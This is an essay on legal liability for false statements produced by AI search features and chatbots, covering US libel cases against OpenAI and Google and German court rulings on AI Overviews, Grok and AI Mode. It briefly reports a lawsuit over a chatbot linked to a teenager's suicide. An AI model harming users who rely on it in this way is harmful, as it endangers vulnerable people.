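As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a language model's answer to a search query. Baughman wrote in February that no court had explicitly extended the law to the output of generative AI, and in August Crowell & Moring still called the question "an issue of first impression", meaning that courts had not decided it before. The firm mentions a 2024 ruling, *Ryan v. X Corp.*, in which a judge held that a website keeps its protection when it uses generative AI to moderate posts. But deciding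 which posts to remove is traditionally a publisher's task, and nobody in that case claimed that the AI had written a false answer.

One reason for the delay is that AI companies have seldom asked for a ruling. Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation* notes that in May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appeared to distance AI companies from Section 230 when a senator asked him about it. OpenAI then relied on ordinary libel defenses when Mark Walters, a radio host, sued it over a story ChatGPT had invented about him. Google did the same when it moved to dismiss Starbuck's case, and Judge Adams's July 2026 opinion denying the motion does not mention Section 230. Google may still raise it later in the case.

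The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* suggests that OpenAI's choice was tactical, since a company that can win on other grounds has no reason to risk a damaging precedent. Pete Furlong, who worked on a case against the chatbot company Character.AI, told Nolan that by not claiming Section 230, the company was in a way recognising that the defence probably wouldn't work. As an opponent in the case, Furlong had reason to read it that way. Both explanations could be true, and either way judges have had few chances to decide the question.

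Even after a trial judge rules, an appeal may take a long time. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed appeals that Meta had brought immediately after a lower court refused it protection under Section 230. *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (Cope, 2026) criticises the decision for making it harder for online services, including small ones, to escape a lawsuit early. If a California trial judge refused to protect an AI Overview, the operator might have to defend the whole case before an appeals court would consider the point, and the court would never consider it if the two sides settled first.

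## What a person harmed by an answer must prove in a US court

Even if Section 230 doesn't protect Google, Harlow Roofing still has to prove libel. State rules vary, but a plaintiff generally has to prove five things: a false statement of fact that damages its reputation, publication to someone else, identification (the statement is about the plaintiff), fault by the defendant, and damage.

### From the false statement to the damage

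"The owner of Harlow Roofing served a prison sentence for tax evasion" is clearly a statement of fact. "Harlow is one of the less impressive roofers in the county" is an opinion, and Harlow could not sue over it. Courts also overlook small errors if the gist is true. If the owner had gone to prison for tax evasion, an answer that got only the year wrong would give Harlow no case. The gist matters most when an answer overstates its source, for example by reporting a fraud verdict when the source describes a fraud suit that was settled. Many people who would hire a roofer that had once settled with an angry customer would not hire a proven fraudster, though Google might argue that the suit alone ruins a roofer's reputation and a verdict adds little.

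In libel law, a statement counts as published if at least one person other than the plaintiff received it. Courts presume that somebody read a newspaper article, but a search engine doesn't distribute identical copies of its answer to every reader. If Harlow's owner looks up the firm, sees the claim about prison and takes a screenshot, the screenshot proves only that Google showed the claim to the owner. The homeowner may have seen different wording or no answer at all. Google's logs might show what the homeowner saw, but Harlow can demand them only in discovery, when both sides must hand over evidence, and it normally reaches that stage only if its complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

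A firm can usually prove easily that an answer is about it, because the answer names it. Even when the system has confused Harlow with Harlowe, the answer is about Harlow. The Supreme Court decided a similar case, *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985). A credit-reporting agency had told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. A former employee of the contractor had actually filed, and a 17-year-old student whom the agency paid to check court papers had attributed the filing to the contractor. The Court let the contractor keep its award of $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages.

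The contractor didn't have to prove how much business it had lost, because the court considered the credit report a private matter. Under the court's earlier ruling in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a plaintiff who shows only carelessness has to prove actual harm when the statement concerns the public. Harlow would compare its case to the contractor's, and Google would reply that the agency sent a confidential report to five businesses, whereas anyone can ask a search engine about a roofer. Harlow would be wise to keep records of every customer who cancelled.

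### Whose state of mind counts

The kind of fault a plaintiff has to prove depends on who the plaintiff is. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove actual malice, and the Supreme Court soon extended the rule to other public figures. Actual malice means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it doesn't require spite. A private person or a small firm like Harlow usually has to prove only negligence, which is a lack of reasonable care.

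Actual malice is an awkward test to apply to a sentence that no human wrote. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, Volokh writes that the knowledge that counts is the company's and not the AI's, so a plaintiff couldn't rely on the internal states that some researchers think track truth in language models. Adams explains that the plaintiff must also show that the people in the organisation who were responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. At a newspaper, those people would be the reporter and the editor. There is hardly any case law on who they would be at a search company, but they might be the engineers, the staff who handle complaints or the lawyers who open the letters.

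The Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that a reckless defendant must have seriously doubted the truth of what it published. Google knows that some of its future answers will be false, but that doesn't make anyone there doubt a particular sentence about a particular person. A public figure would therefore have trouble arguing that the company was reckless about the whole system. In practice, a public figure will usually need to tell the company about the falsehood and then show that it kept appearing. Volokh thinks this might be enough to prove recklessness.

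It is harder to prove that a company knew a claim was false when the claim appears in a generated answer than when it appears in an article. Suppose a well-known roofer tells Google that an answer accusing the roofer of tax evasion is false, and a week later the system writes that the roofer was convicted of insurance fraud. Google knew that the first claim was false, but nobody there had considered the second. A court could find it enough that Google knew its system made up crimes about the roofer, or it could require proof that Google knew the exact claim was false.

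Negligence is easier to apply to software because it concerns what the company did. A court can ask how the company tested the system, whether a simple comparison of names would have kept Harlowe's bankruptcy out of an answer about Harlow, and what the comparison would have cost. Harlow would still need evidence on each point, probably from an expert.

### Why Mark Walters lost

Mark Walters, the radio host who sued OpenAI, had very little of that evidence. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group that had Riehl on its board and Walters as a spokesman. ChatGPT's summary said that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling from the foundation. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that this was false.

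In January 2024, the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia refused to dismiss Walters's case against OpenAI. Its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* gave no reasons. On 19 May 2025, after discovery, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, meaning that the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the decision at length.

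Cason first held that the summary was not defamatory. Under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about the plaintiff. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce made-up information, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and was using a version whose training data ended before the lawsuit began. Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in that position would have checked the claim before believing it, and noted that Riehl had not believed it. This reasoning depends heavily on what Riehl knew. A homeowner who looks up a roofer has no inside knowledge of the firm and may never have noticed a mistake in the search engine's answers.

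Walters also failed to prove fault. His lawyer argued, according to the ABA Journal, that a prudent man would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements about others". Cason answered that a publisher isn't negligent just because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise OpenAI would be liable for every error, however careful it had been, which would be strict liability. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company led the industry in reducing such errors, and Walters didn't call anyone to dispute it. Cason treated him as a public figure and found no actual malice for much the same reasons.

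Knowing that some answers will be wrong is not in itself negligence, just as a newspaper is not negligent merely because it knows that it will print some false stories. But a plaintiff could still show that a company skipped an easy check that would have caught the error. Eric Goldman's blog also points out that if courts judge negligence by industry practice, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the standard it has to meet.

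Finally, Walters admitted in his deposition that the summary had done him no harm. He couldn't get punitive damages either, partly because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction. On his blog, Goldman calls the lawsuit "terrible" and thinks it offers limited guidance for other cases. That seems fair, since the only known reader didn't believe the claim and Walters lost nothing because of it.

### Robby Starbuck's twenty-two statements

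Robby Starbuck, an activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says its AI tools produced between 14 August and 17 October that year. They include accusations of rape and claims that he was convicted of assault and pleaded guilty after shooting a man in the leg. Four place him at the US Capitol riot on 6 January 2021. Starbuck says all 22 statements are false, and Google doesn't claim that any are true.

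Starbuck had been complaining since December 2023, when he posted on X that Bard, then Google's chatbot, was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee emailed him the same day, but wrote in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google's legal department later received letters from him dated 31 July and 12 August 2025, and the first of the 22 statements came two days after the second letter. Starbuck is suing over these later statements. The Bard statements are only background, although Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the case as being about Bard.

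On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams rejected Google's three arguments for dismissing the case, which concerned damages, publication and actual malice. At this stage, a Delaware judge accepts the plaintiff's factual claims as true and asks whether the plaintiff could conceivably win, a lower standard than the plausibility that federal courts require. The Hoover Institution calls Delaware's rules "unusually permissive" in its description of *Can AI Libel You?*, a talk by Volokh and Bambauer (2026).

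Starbuck's most striking claim about publication was that 2,843,917 people had received false statements about him, a figure that came from Google's AI. Google objected that he wanted the court to believe the AI about this number while claiming that it constantly lied about him. That is a good point, and Volokh thinks that what an AI "admits" is not evidence at all. A language model can make up a precise number of users, just as Starbuck says Google's made up an ex-wife. But Delaware required only a possibility, and Adams thought it possible that the system had tracked its users and reported the number correctly.

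Starbuck also described two people who had approached him in person. One was a woman whose mothers' group had been deciding whether to support his business causes when a member found an AI biography that mentioned assault allegations. The other was a stranger who believed Starbuck had been at the riot. These two are better evidence than the 2.8 million if he can find them, which his lawyer conceded might be a problem later. Brittain (2025), in *Google asks court to dismiss conservative influencer's AI defamation lawsuit*, reports that Google objected that Starbuck hadn't named anyone who was "actually misled". Adams replied that Starbuck didn't need names yet, and that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a recipient believed the statement, unlike the test Google drew from Walters's case.

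On actual malice, Adams relied most on the letters to the legal department. She had not seen them and didn't know which falsehoods they mentioned. But it was possible that they listed the same 22 claims and reached people who could stop those claims, and that those people did nothing. She also let Starbuck rely on another AI output stating that Google had deliberately engineered the AI to damage him. At trial he will have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

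Google based its argument about damages on the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives. Courts there don't presume that a libel has done harm. Adams held that emotional distress was sufficient harm even under Tennessee law, and Starbuck had said he feared that someone would attack his family over the accusations.

The decision doesn't establish that a company can be liable for what its AI writes. Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams took no position on whether such claims are ultimately viable. Walters had also survived a motion to dismiss but lost 16 months later.

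### The other lawsuits

Other plaintiffs have described errors much like the ones about Harlow.

| Lawsuit | What the AI output claimed | Closest Harlow version | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | A lawsuit accused him of embezzlement | F: claim in no source | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| *Starbuck v. Google* | Sexual assaults, a shooting, a criminal record | F: claim in no source | Survived a motion to dismiss in July 2026 |
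| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | The state attorney general had sued the firm | F: claim in no source | Returned to Minnesota state court in January 2026 |
| *Battle v. Microsoft* | A namesake's conviction | E: merger | Sent to arbitration in October 2024 |
| *Keene v. Google* | Another man's life sentence, later gun dealing | E: merger, then D: overstatement | Amended complaint filed in October 2026 |
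| Grybniak's suits against Google and X | A court had found that he committed fraud | D: overstatement | Both new in June 2026 |

Wolf River Electric, which installs solar panels in Minnesota, is the plaintiff most like Harlow. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the firm's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. Former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google results that the firm had settled a suit by the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. The firm says the AI Overview linked to several pages, none of which contained the claim.

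One Wolf River customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the company's chief executive explained that the story was false. Unlike Walters, Wolf River therefore has a reader who acted on the answer and a loss it can quantify. It also appears to be a private plaintiff, so it may need to prove only negligence. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), Volokh calls its case "considerably stronger" than earlier ones. Wolf River's total losses are more doubtful than the loss of that one contract. The company put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million, and three months later estimated its damages at between $110 million and $210 million.

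So far the two sides have mostly fought over which court should hear the case. Google wanted a federal court, which large companies often prefer because they worry that state courts favour local plaintiffs. Google had 30 days to move the case after learning how much money was at stake. Wolf River's letter of 14 March 2025 gave the $24.7 million figure, but Google didn't try to move the case until 9 June.

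Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, sued Microsoft after its Bing search engine combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. Bing went beyond the usual links to pages about each man and presented them as one person. A federal judge in Maryland sent the case to private arbitration under Microsoft's terms of service, so it did not produce what might have been the first ruling on merged identities. The terms bound Battle because he used Microsoft's services, although that use was unrelated to what Bing showed other people about him.

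James Keene sued Google over a false AI Overview, and the error changed while the lawsuit was under way. Keene had gone to prison for a drug conspiracy and helped the FBI by befriending Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Apple TV dramatised the story in *Black Bird*. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that in May 2025 AI Overviews stated that Keene was serving a life sentence, and later that it was for murdering three women. Hall is the one serving life, so the system had probably merged the two men. Keene complained within days, and says Google apologised privately for an "unknown error".

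In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let part of the case proceed despite Google's argument that AI Overviews are not statements of fact. Keene alleges in his amended complaint that the claim about a life sentence appeared again in June 2026. He also cites newer descriptions of him as a "drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene says he never sold guns and was no kingpin, but these descriptions exaggerate a real conviction, so Google has a better argument that their gist is true than it has for the life sentence. The court treats him as a limited public figure, meaning a public figure only for matters connected to his public story, so he must prove actual malice. His early complaints are good evidence that Google knew about the life sentence claim, but weaker evidence that anyone there knew about the gun claim.

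Sergii Grybniak's suits resemble the case in which "sued for fraud" became "found to have committed fraud". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, accused him of fraud and of selling crypto tokens without registering them. A court ruled against him on registration but left the fraud allegations for trial, and he then settled without admitting anything. He says that AI output from Google and X attributed a finding of fraud or deception to a federal court, even after he told both companies about the error. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, counts these as the eighth and ninth US claims over AI output and notes that people often sue newspapers for this kind of exaggeration.

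Grybniak's position is slightly worse than Harlow's would be. Grybniak's settlement included a $100,000 penalty and orders under two provisions of a securities law that forbid misleading investors, even unintentionally. Google and X can argue that an ordinary reader would see little difference between misleading investors in this way and fraud. Harlow settled with a private customer, and no court made any order against it.

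### The reader who believed the answer

If the answer wrongly described Harlow as insured, and the homeowner lost a deposit as a result, the homeowner's most natural claim is negligent misrepresentation. The homeowner can't sue for libel, because the answer wasn't about the homeowner. Under the version of negligent misrepresentation that many states follow, a business that carelessly supplies false information for others to use in their transactions must compensate people who reasonably relied on it. But courts limit this duty to the people, or the small group, whom the supplier meant to guide. An accountant who prepares a report for a particular lender may owe that lender a duty of care, but a newspaper normally owes no such duty to readers who invest because of an article.

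A search answer has something in common with both. The system composes it for one person's question, as an accountant might, but it answers anyone who asks and charges no fee. A Utah court considered a similar problem in *Rosenberg v. Harwood* (2011). Lauren Rosenberg had followed walking directions from Google Maps along a road without pavements, and a car hit her. The judge held that Google owed her no duty because it was publishing information to the public, even though it had customised the result for one user. A state trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, but an operator would cite it against the homeowner.

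The leading case on dangerous information is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued Putnam, which had bought copies from a British publisher and sold them in the United States. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Putnam. Product liability law makes sellers pay for injuries from defective goods even when they have been careful, but the judges declined to extend it to the ideas and expression in a book. They feared that the threat of such lawsuits would discourage people from sharing ideas. They also held that a publisher has no duty to check its books' accuracy unless it takes on that duty.

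The plaintiffs had a good counterexample in aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products. Pilots depend on the information in a chart much as mushroom pickers depend on a field guide. The Ninth Circuit answered that a chart is a highly technical tool, like a compass, whereas the mushroom book was more like a book on how to use a compass. It added in passing that software might also count as a product if it fails to do what its designers intended. The homeowner's lawyer would argue that an AI Overview is a faulty tool, and Google would respond that it is more like a book.

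Putnam also had a stronger defense than a search operator would, because it neither wrote nor edited the encyclopedia. The court didn't decide what the authors owed their readers. An operator whose own system wrote the advice about mushrooms is closer to the authors than to Putnam, which should help someone who was poisoned after following an answer. It helps the homeowner less, because courts in negligence cases are generally more willing to compensate bodily injury than a purely financial loss such as a deposit.

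The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) suggests that claims about design and the duty of care may expose AI developers to more liability than claims about publishing. Its main example is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss most of the mother's claims, partly because the risks of such human-like chatbots were foreseeable. But Conway treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, not the ideas or expression in it. The homeowner complains only that the answer contained a false statement, so the claim is mostly about expression, which Conway did not treat as a product.

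The homeowner is therefore in a weaker position than Harlow. Libel law already assumes that a publisher owes a duty to anyone it names, but the homeowner must first persuade a court that Google owed its readers a duty of care. Even if the court agrees, Google can argue that the homeowner chose to rely on the answer and could have asked Harlow for proof of insurance. It may also invoke Section 230 if the error came from a web page. Few people will hire a lawyer to recover a roofing deposit.

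### Whether the output is protected speech

Operators can also invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech. It isn't a complete defense to libel, since newspapers have it too and still lose libel cases. In those cases, it mainly affects what fault the plaintiff must prove, such as actual malice. When readers sue because they relied on bad information, it is one reason that courts like the one in *Winter* are reluctant to create new duties.

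In *Garcia*, the company argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech. Judge Conway said she was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She did let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. That may be the stronger argument for search engines, since people have an interest in getting answers whether or not a machine can express anything. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review her decision in that case.

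## How courts outside the United States decide whose statement it is

German courts have moved faster than American ones and have already ordered companies to stop showing false AI output. They can act quickly because a person who only wants a false statement to stop does not have to prove fault. If Harlow Roofing were a Munich firm, it could ask a court to forbid the sentence about its owner's prison term without showing that Google had been careless. It would need to prove fault only to get damages. Much therefore depends on whose statement the sentence is, because this usually determines whether Google broke the law as soon as its system displayed the sentence or only when it ignored a complaint.

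### Direct and indirect infringers

LG München I (2026), from one of Munich's two regional courts, is the most detailed German judgment on AI Overviews so far. It sets out the general rules for direct and indirect infringers. A direct infringer causes a violation by its own conduct. An indirect infringer willingly contributes in some other way, such as by supporting or exploiting what somebody else does, when it could lawfully have prevented the violation. The blogger who falsely wrote that Harlow lost its licence is a direct infringer, while the company that hosts the blog is at most an indirect one and normally has to act only after somebody tells it about the post.

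A service can also become directly responsible for someone else's words by adopting them, which German law calls *Zu-eigen-Machen* ("making something one's own"). Courts ask whether a sensible average user, considering everything on the page, would think the service had visibly taken responsibility for the content, and they are supposed to be cautious about concluding that it had. In 2017 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, found that a review portal had adopted a patient's review of a clinic by changing it without asking the patient. Because the test depends on how the content appears to users, a company can adopt a claim even if none of its employees believe it.

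EU law adds three exemptions from liability, which are now in the Digital Services Act of 2022. Article 4 protects services that merely transmit other people's information, such as internet providers. Article 5 covers the temporary copies that some services make to speed up transmission. Article 6, the hosting exemption, protects a service that stores information at a user's request, unless it knows the content is illegal and fails to remove it promptly. The act doesn't assign search engines to any of the three, so courts have to decide which one applies to them.

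All three exemptions cover information that somebody else supplied, and the act's preamble excludes information that comes from the service itself. A German court that finds a statement to be Google's own has therefore largely settled that the EU exemptions don't apply. Section 230 similarly distinguishes a service's own content from other people's, but it protects a service even after a complaint, and the hosting exemption in Article 6 does not. Article 6 also lets courts order a host to stop a violation, as LG München I pointed out, so it matters more for damages than for injunctions.

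### Autocomplete in 2013 and search results in 2018

Google's defence in Munich rested on two rulings by the Federal Court of Justice. The first, of 14 May 2013, concerned autocomplete. A businessman who sold food supplements and cosmetics online found that when people typed his name into Google, it suggested adding "Scientology" or "fraud". The judges held that users could take this to mean that he was actually connected with both. Google's own program had put the words together from other people's searches, so the suggestions were Google's own content. But the judges did not make Google liable for every false suggestion, and required it to act only once it knew of a violation.

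The ruling of 27 February 2018 concerned ordinary search results. A couple wanted Google to stop linking to forum posts that insulted them, and they lost. The court held that Google had not adopted the posts by making them easy to find. It reasoned that nobody could reasonably expect a search engine to check every page before linking to it, and that without search engines people couldn't make sense of the mass of data on the internet. Google also has no contact with the people who write the pages, so it can't easily investigate what they say. Google therefore has to act only after it receives specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance.

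That standard is hard for Harlow to meet. If a snippet repeats the blogger's claim about the licence, Harlow could send Google a copy of its current licence, which might be enough. But if the blogger had written that Harlow's roofs leak, Google couldn't tell at first glance who was right, and could keep the link.

In the autocomplete ruling, the court treated the suggestions as Google's own content but still made Google's duty to act depend on notice. Classifying an AI Overview as Google's own content therefore doesn't settle when Google has to act.

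### Two publishers and the word "Betrugsmasche"

The claimants before LG München I were a publishing house with twelve imprints and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When people typed the name of the publisher's online shop, Verlagshaus24, Google's autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). On 20 January 2026, the AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. A second search six days later produced another "Yes" and much the same accusation. The overviews also described how the supposed scam worked, including bills that followed phone calls that had never taken place, and told readers what to do about it.

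The system had confused the publishers with other companies, much as it confused Harlow with Harlowe. Both overviews linked to a law firm's warning about one of those companies, but the warning didn't mention the publishers. This kind of mistake is harder to spot than a misspelt name, because a reader who trusts the link has no reason to suspect that a second company is involved.

The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

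Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information, and that the complaint had not shown an obvious violation. It also produced customer reviews and forum posts about subscriptions that people had paid for but not received, unjustified reminders and unfriendly service. Some of these resembled parts of the overviews, but none connected the publishers with the other companies.

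### Why the Munich court held Google directly responsible

The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) held on 28 May 2026 that the overviews were Google's own statements and that Google was a direct infringer. It gave several reasons, which are not all equally strong and do not all apply to the same answers.

The court began with the wording. The system had summarised the results in its own words and arranged them under headings that no source used, from the features of the scam to the advice for victims. This point is not very convincing alone. It applies to nearly every AI Overview, including a faithful paraphrase, and a court reporter also chooses the words and the order when summarising a witness's evidence, without accusing anyone. The opening "Yes" is better evidence. Someone who searches for a company's name and "scam" is in effect asking whether the company is a fraud, and "yes" answers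 that question rather than reporting what others have said.

The judges relied mainly on the claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the other companies or described them as often switching between names. This is by far the court's best reason, because those statements couldn't belong to anyone else. It would apply equally to the prison sentence the system invented for Harlow, the bankruptcy that was actually Harlowe's, and the fraud verdict the system made out of a lawsuit, but not to the blogger's claim about the licence.

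The court also pointed to Google's control over the AI, since Google introduced it, offers it to the public, and is the only one that can influence its algorithms. But Google also controls the algorithms that rank links, and in 2018 the Federal Court of Justice did not treat it as the author of the linked pages. Control seems to matter here because the AI also produces a new statement. A company that controls a system can be expected to take responsibility for statements the system adds, but not for everything on the pages it finds.

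Another reason was that Google can't phone every website owner but can compare an overview with the pages behind it, automatically if necessary. The audit by Xu and colleagues suggests that this is feasible, though their model checked overviews after they had been generated, and a search engine would have to make the comparison in moments. Such a check also catches only what the system added. The false claim "Harlow lost its licence last year" would pass because it also appears in the blog.

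Finally, the court decided that people don't need AI Overviews, because ordinary links already let them find their way through the mass of data. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, thinks this point gives the reasoning its force, since search engines lose their special treatment once the service is no longer indispensable. That explains why Google should lose a privilege, but not why the words are Google's. Autocomplete isn't indispensable either, yet the Federal Court of Justice still required notice for it. Google's reply was also weak, because it told the judges at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible but offered no evidence.

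The court also rejected Google's argument that source links show readers whose claims they are reading. It worried that accepting this argument would leave people with no one to sue over an invented claim.

Newspapers correctly summarized the judgment as holding Google directly liable, but they left out a reservation. The court raised the possibility that the duty to check might begin only with a complaint, but didn't decide the point because the publishers had complained by email and through the form. It did refuse to limit the duty to obvious violations, since Google had the sources and could check them. In Munich, Harlow could therefore count on an order if Google ignored its complaint about the prison sentence. It is less clear whether Google would have broken the law before Harlow complained.

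### What the court ordered and what it refused

The court forbade Google to repeat eight statements about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary in AI Overviews like the two in the case. Each violation could cost Google up to €250,000. The court refused to limit the order to Germany and made Google pay 80% of the court costs. The order is an interim injunction, which a court grants in fast proceedings on evidence such as affidavits, without the full proof that a trial requires. The publishers didn't ask for damages and got none.

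The publishers lost on two points. One overview had linked them to a debt collection agency. They had produced nothing to show that this was false, and the court did not think that working with a debt collector damages a company's reputation enough to make Google prove the claim true. The publishers also wanted to forbid the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, but neither overview contained it. Readers might have drawn that conclusion, but a court can't prohibit an opinion that readers form.

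LG München I required Google to make a credible case that the more damaging claims were true, and a few reviews by unknown customers weren't enough. The court added that even if some claims came from reviews, Google had adopted them when its system used them to build its own statements in different words. This reasoning matters for the version of the Harlow result that is hardest under Section 230, the faithful paraphrase of the blog. If other courts follow it, the blogger's story would become Google's own statement when its system reworded it as plain fact, and Google would have to show that Harlow had lost its licence.

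The judges treated the accusation of dubious business practices as an opinion, which German law protects even when it is harsh and unreasonable. They forbade it anyway because it rested on the false connection with the other companies. They also gave less weight to Google's freedom of expression because an algorithm had produced the opinion, so it wasn't anyone's conviction. The words still counted as Google's own statement. That makes more sense in German law, where a direct infringer only has to cause a violation, than in a philosophy that ties assertion to belief.

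### The perfume case in Berlin

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) reached a different result in a trademark case. A perfume company objected that AI Overviews and AI Mode recommended cheap imitations, known in German as *Duftzwillinge* (scent twins). When someone asked for scent twins of one of the company's brands, the system named the brand and listed sellers of similar perfumes, with links to their websites. The company asked the court to stop Google from advertising perfumes under its trademarks in this way.

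The court refused. Under EU trademark law, a company infringes a mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication and has some control over that use. The judges held that a reasonably attentive user would see the AI functions as a new format for search results and wouldn't expect Google to create content of its own, even if the AI didn't expressly refer to its sources. They also held that Google had no decisive influence on the answer, because its content depended only on which published information matched the query.

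| Question | Munich | Berlin |
|---|---|---|
| What the claimant objected to | False accusations | Trademarks in lists of imitation perfumes |
| Whether the system had added claims of its own | Yes, and this was the main ground | Not the issue in the case |
| What a user sees | A complete answer in its own right | A new format for search results |
| What determines the content | Google's algorithms | Other people's pages that match the query |
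| Whether the claimant relied on Google's inaction after notice | Yes | No, it expressly said it did not |
| Result | Injunction mostly granted | Application rejected |

The two rulings are fairly easy to reconcile, because a statement can be Google's own without being an advertisement for Google's products. Someone who reads that a cheap perfume smells like an expensive one doesn't think Google is selling either, and the EU's highest court had already held in 2010 that Google does not itself use a trademark when it lets advertisers buy the mark as a search keyword. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, both courts asked whether the output was the provider's own statement, and their rulings give some first guidance on when it is. One could draw from them a reasonable rule that attributes a faithful summary to its sources and an invented claim to the operator.

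The reasons are much harder to reconcile. Besides considering whether users think that Google sells perfume, LG Berlin II held that Google does not adopt the content of its AI answers or visibly take responsibility for it. This is the test that the Munich court applied to the publishers. If users see AI answers as only a new format for search results, they presumably see them the same way when they look up a publisher. German judges may decide for themselves what an average user would think. Neither court relied on a survey, and they made different assumptions about that user.

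The Berlin court's account of the technology is weaker than the Munich court's. It found that Google has no influence on the choice of sources, yet Google's own system ranks and selects them. The finding partly reflected the evidence, since the perfume company hadn't shown that Google favoured its advertisers. That is a good reason to reject a claim of bias, but it doesn't show that the source pages alone determine the answer, and in the Munich case they plainly didn't.

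### Grok's post and the wrong professor

Eight months before the Munich judgment, a regional court in Hamburg ruled on a chatbot's false statement. On 6 August 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replied to a user on the social network X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which denied receiving any public money, directly or indirectly. LG Hamburg (2025) prohibited the claim in an interim injunction on 23 September, and heise online's *LG Hamburg* identifies xAI as the losing party.

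The court held that xAI had at least adopted Grok's words by presenting them on Grok's account. Readers would not discount the words just because an AI had written them, since Grok described its statements as based on facts. This is an easier case than an AI Overview, because a post under an account's own name looks like something the account holder has said, whereas an overview sits on a page full of other people's links. The ruling is also thin, since the court explained in only two sentences why xAI was responsible, and xAI submitted nothing to show that the claim was true, although it had the chance.

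Frankfurt's regional court had considered an AI Overview even earlier, on 10 September 2025, in a case that a surgeon brought under competition law. It accepted that a false overview could make Google liable but dismissed the claim because this one was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

The newest ruling, from Aachen in autumn 2026, concerns AI Mode. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes the case of a doctor who had been a professor and senior physician at a university hospital until June. When people searched for his name with the German word for a release from duties, AI Mode generated the claims that he had been suspended, had a criminal conviction and had fought several cases in the labour courts. All of this concerned a different former professor. The doctor learned of the claims from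 a colleague on 28 August and wrote to Google the same day, but Google told him that it would take no action. A lawyer's letter in September didn't help either.

The Aachen court held Google responsible as an infringer and issued an interim injunction forbidding the false answers. As in Munich, the person had complained before going to court, so the judges did not have to decide what duty Google has to someone who hasn't noticed the error yet. The confusion also had a weaker basis than in the publishers' case, where the system had started from a warning about scams and a query containing that word. Here, two men had held similar jobs and both had left them, and the searcher's extra word was enough for the system to attach one man's conviction to the other.

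### Whether the Munich ruling will stand

Google immediately responded to the Munich ruling, "We disagree with the ruling and plan to appeal" (quoted by Xpert.Digital). *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on 15 June that the company was about to appeal. No court appears to have decided an appeal by early December 2026.

The appeal goes to Munich's higher regional court. Some press reports named the Federal Court of Justice instead, but German procedure allows no appeal to that court against a judgment on an interim injunction. The dispute could still reach it if the injunction proceedings were followed by a full lawsuit, which Google can force the publishers to start.

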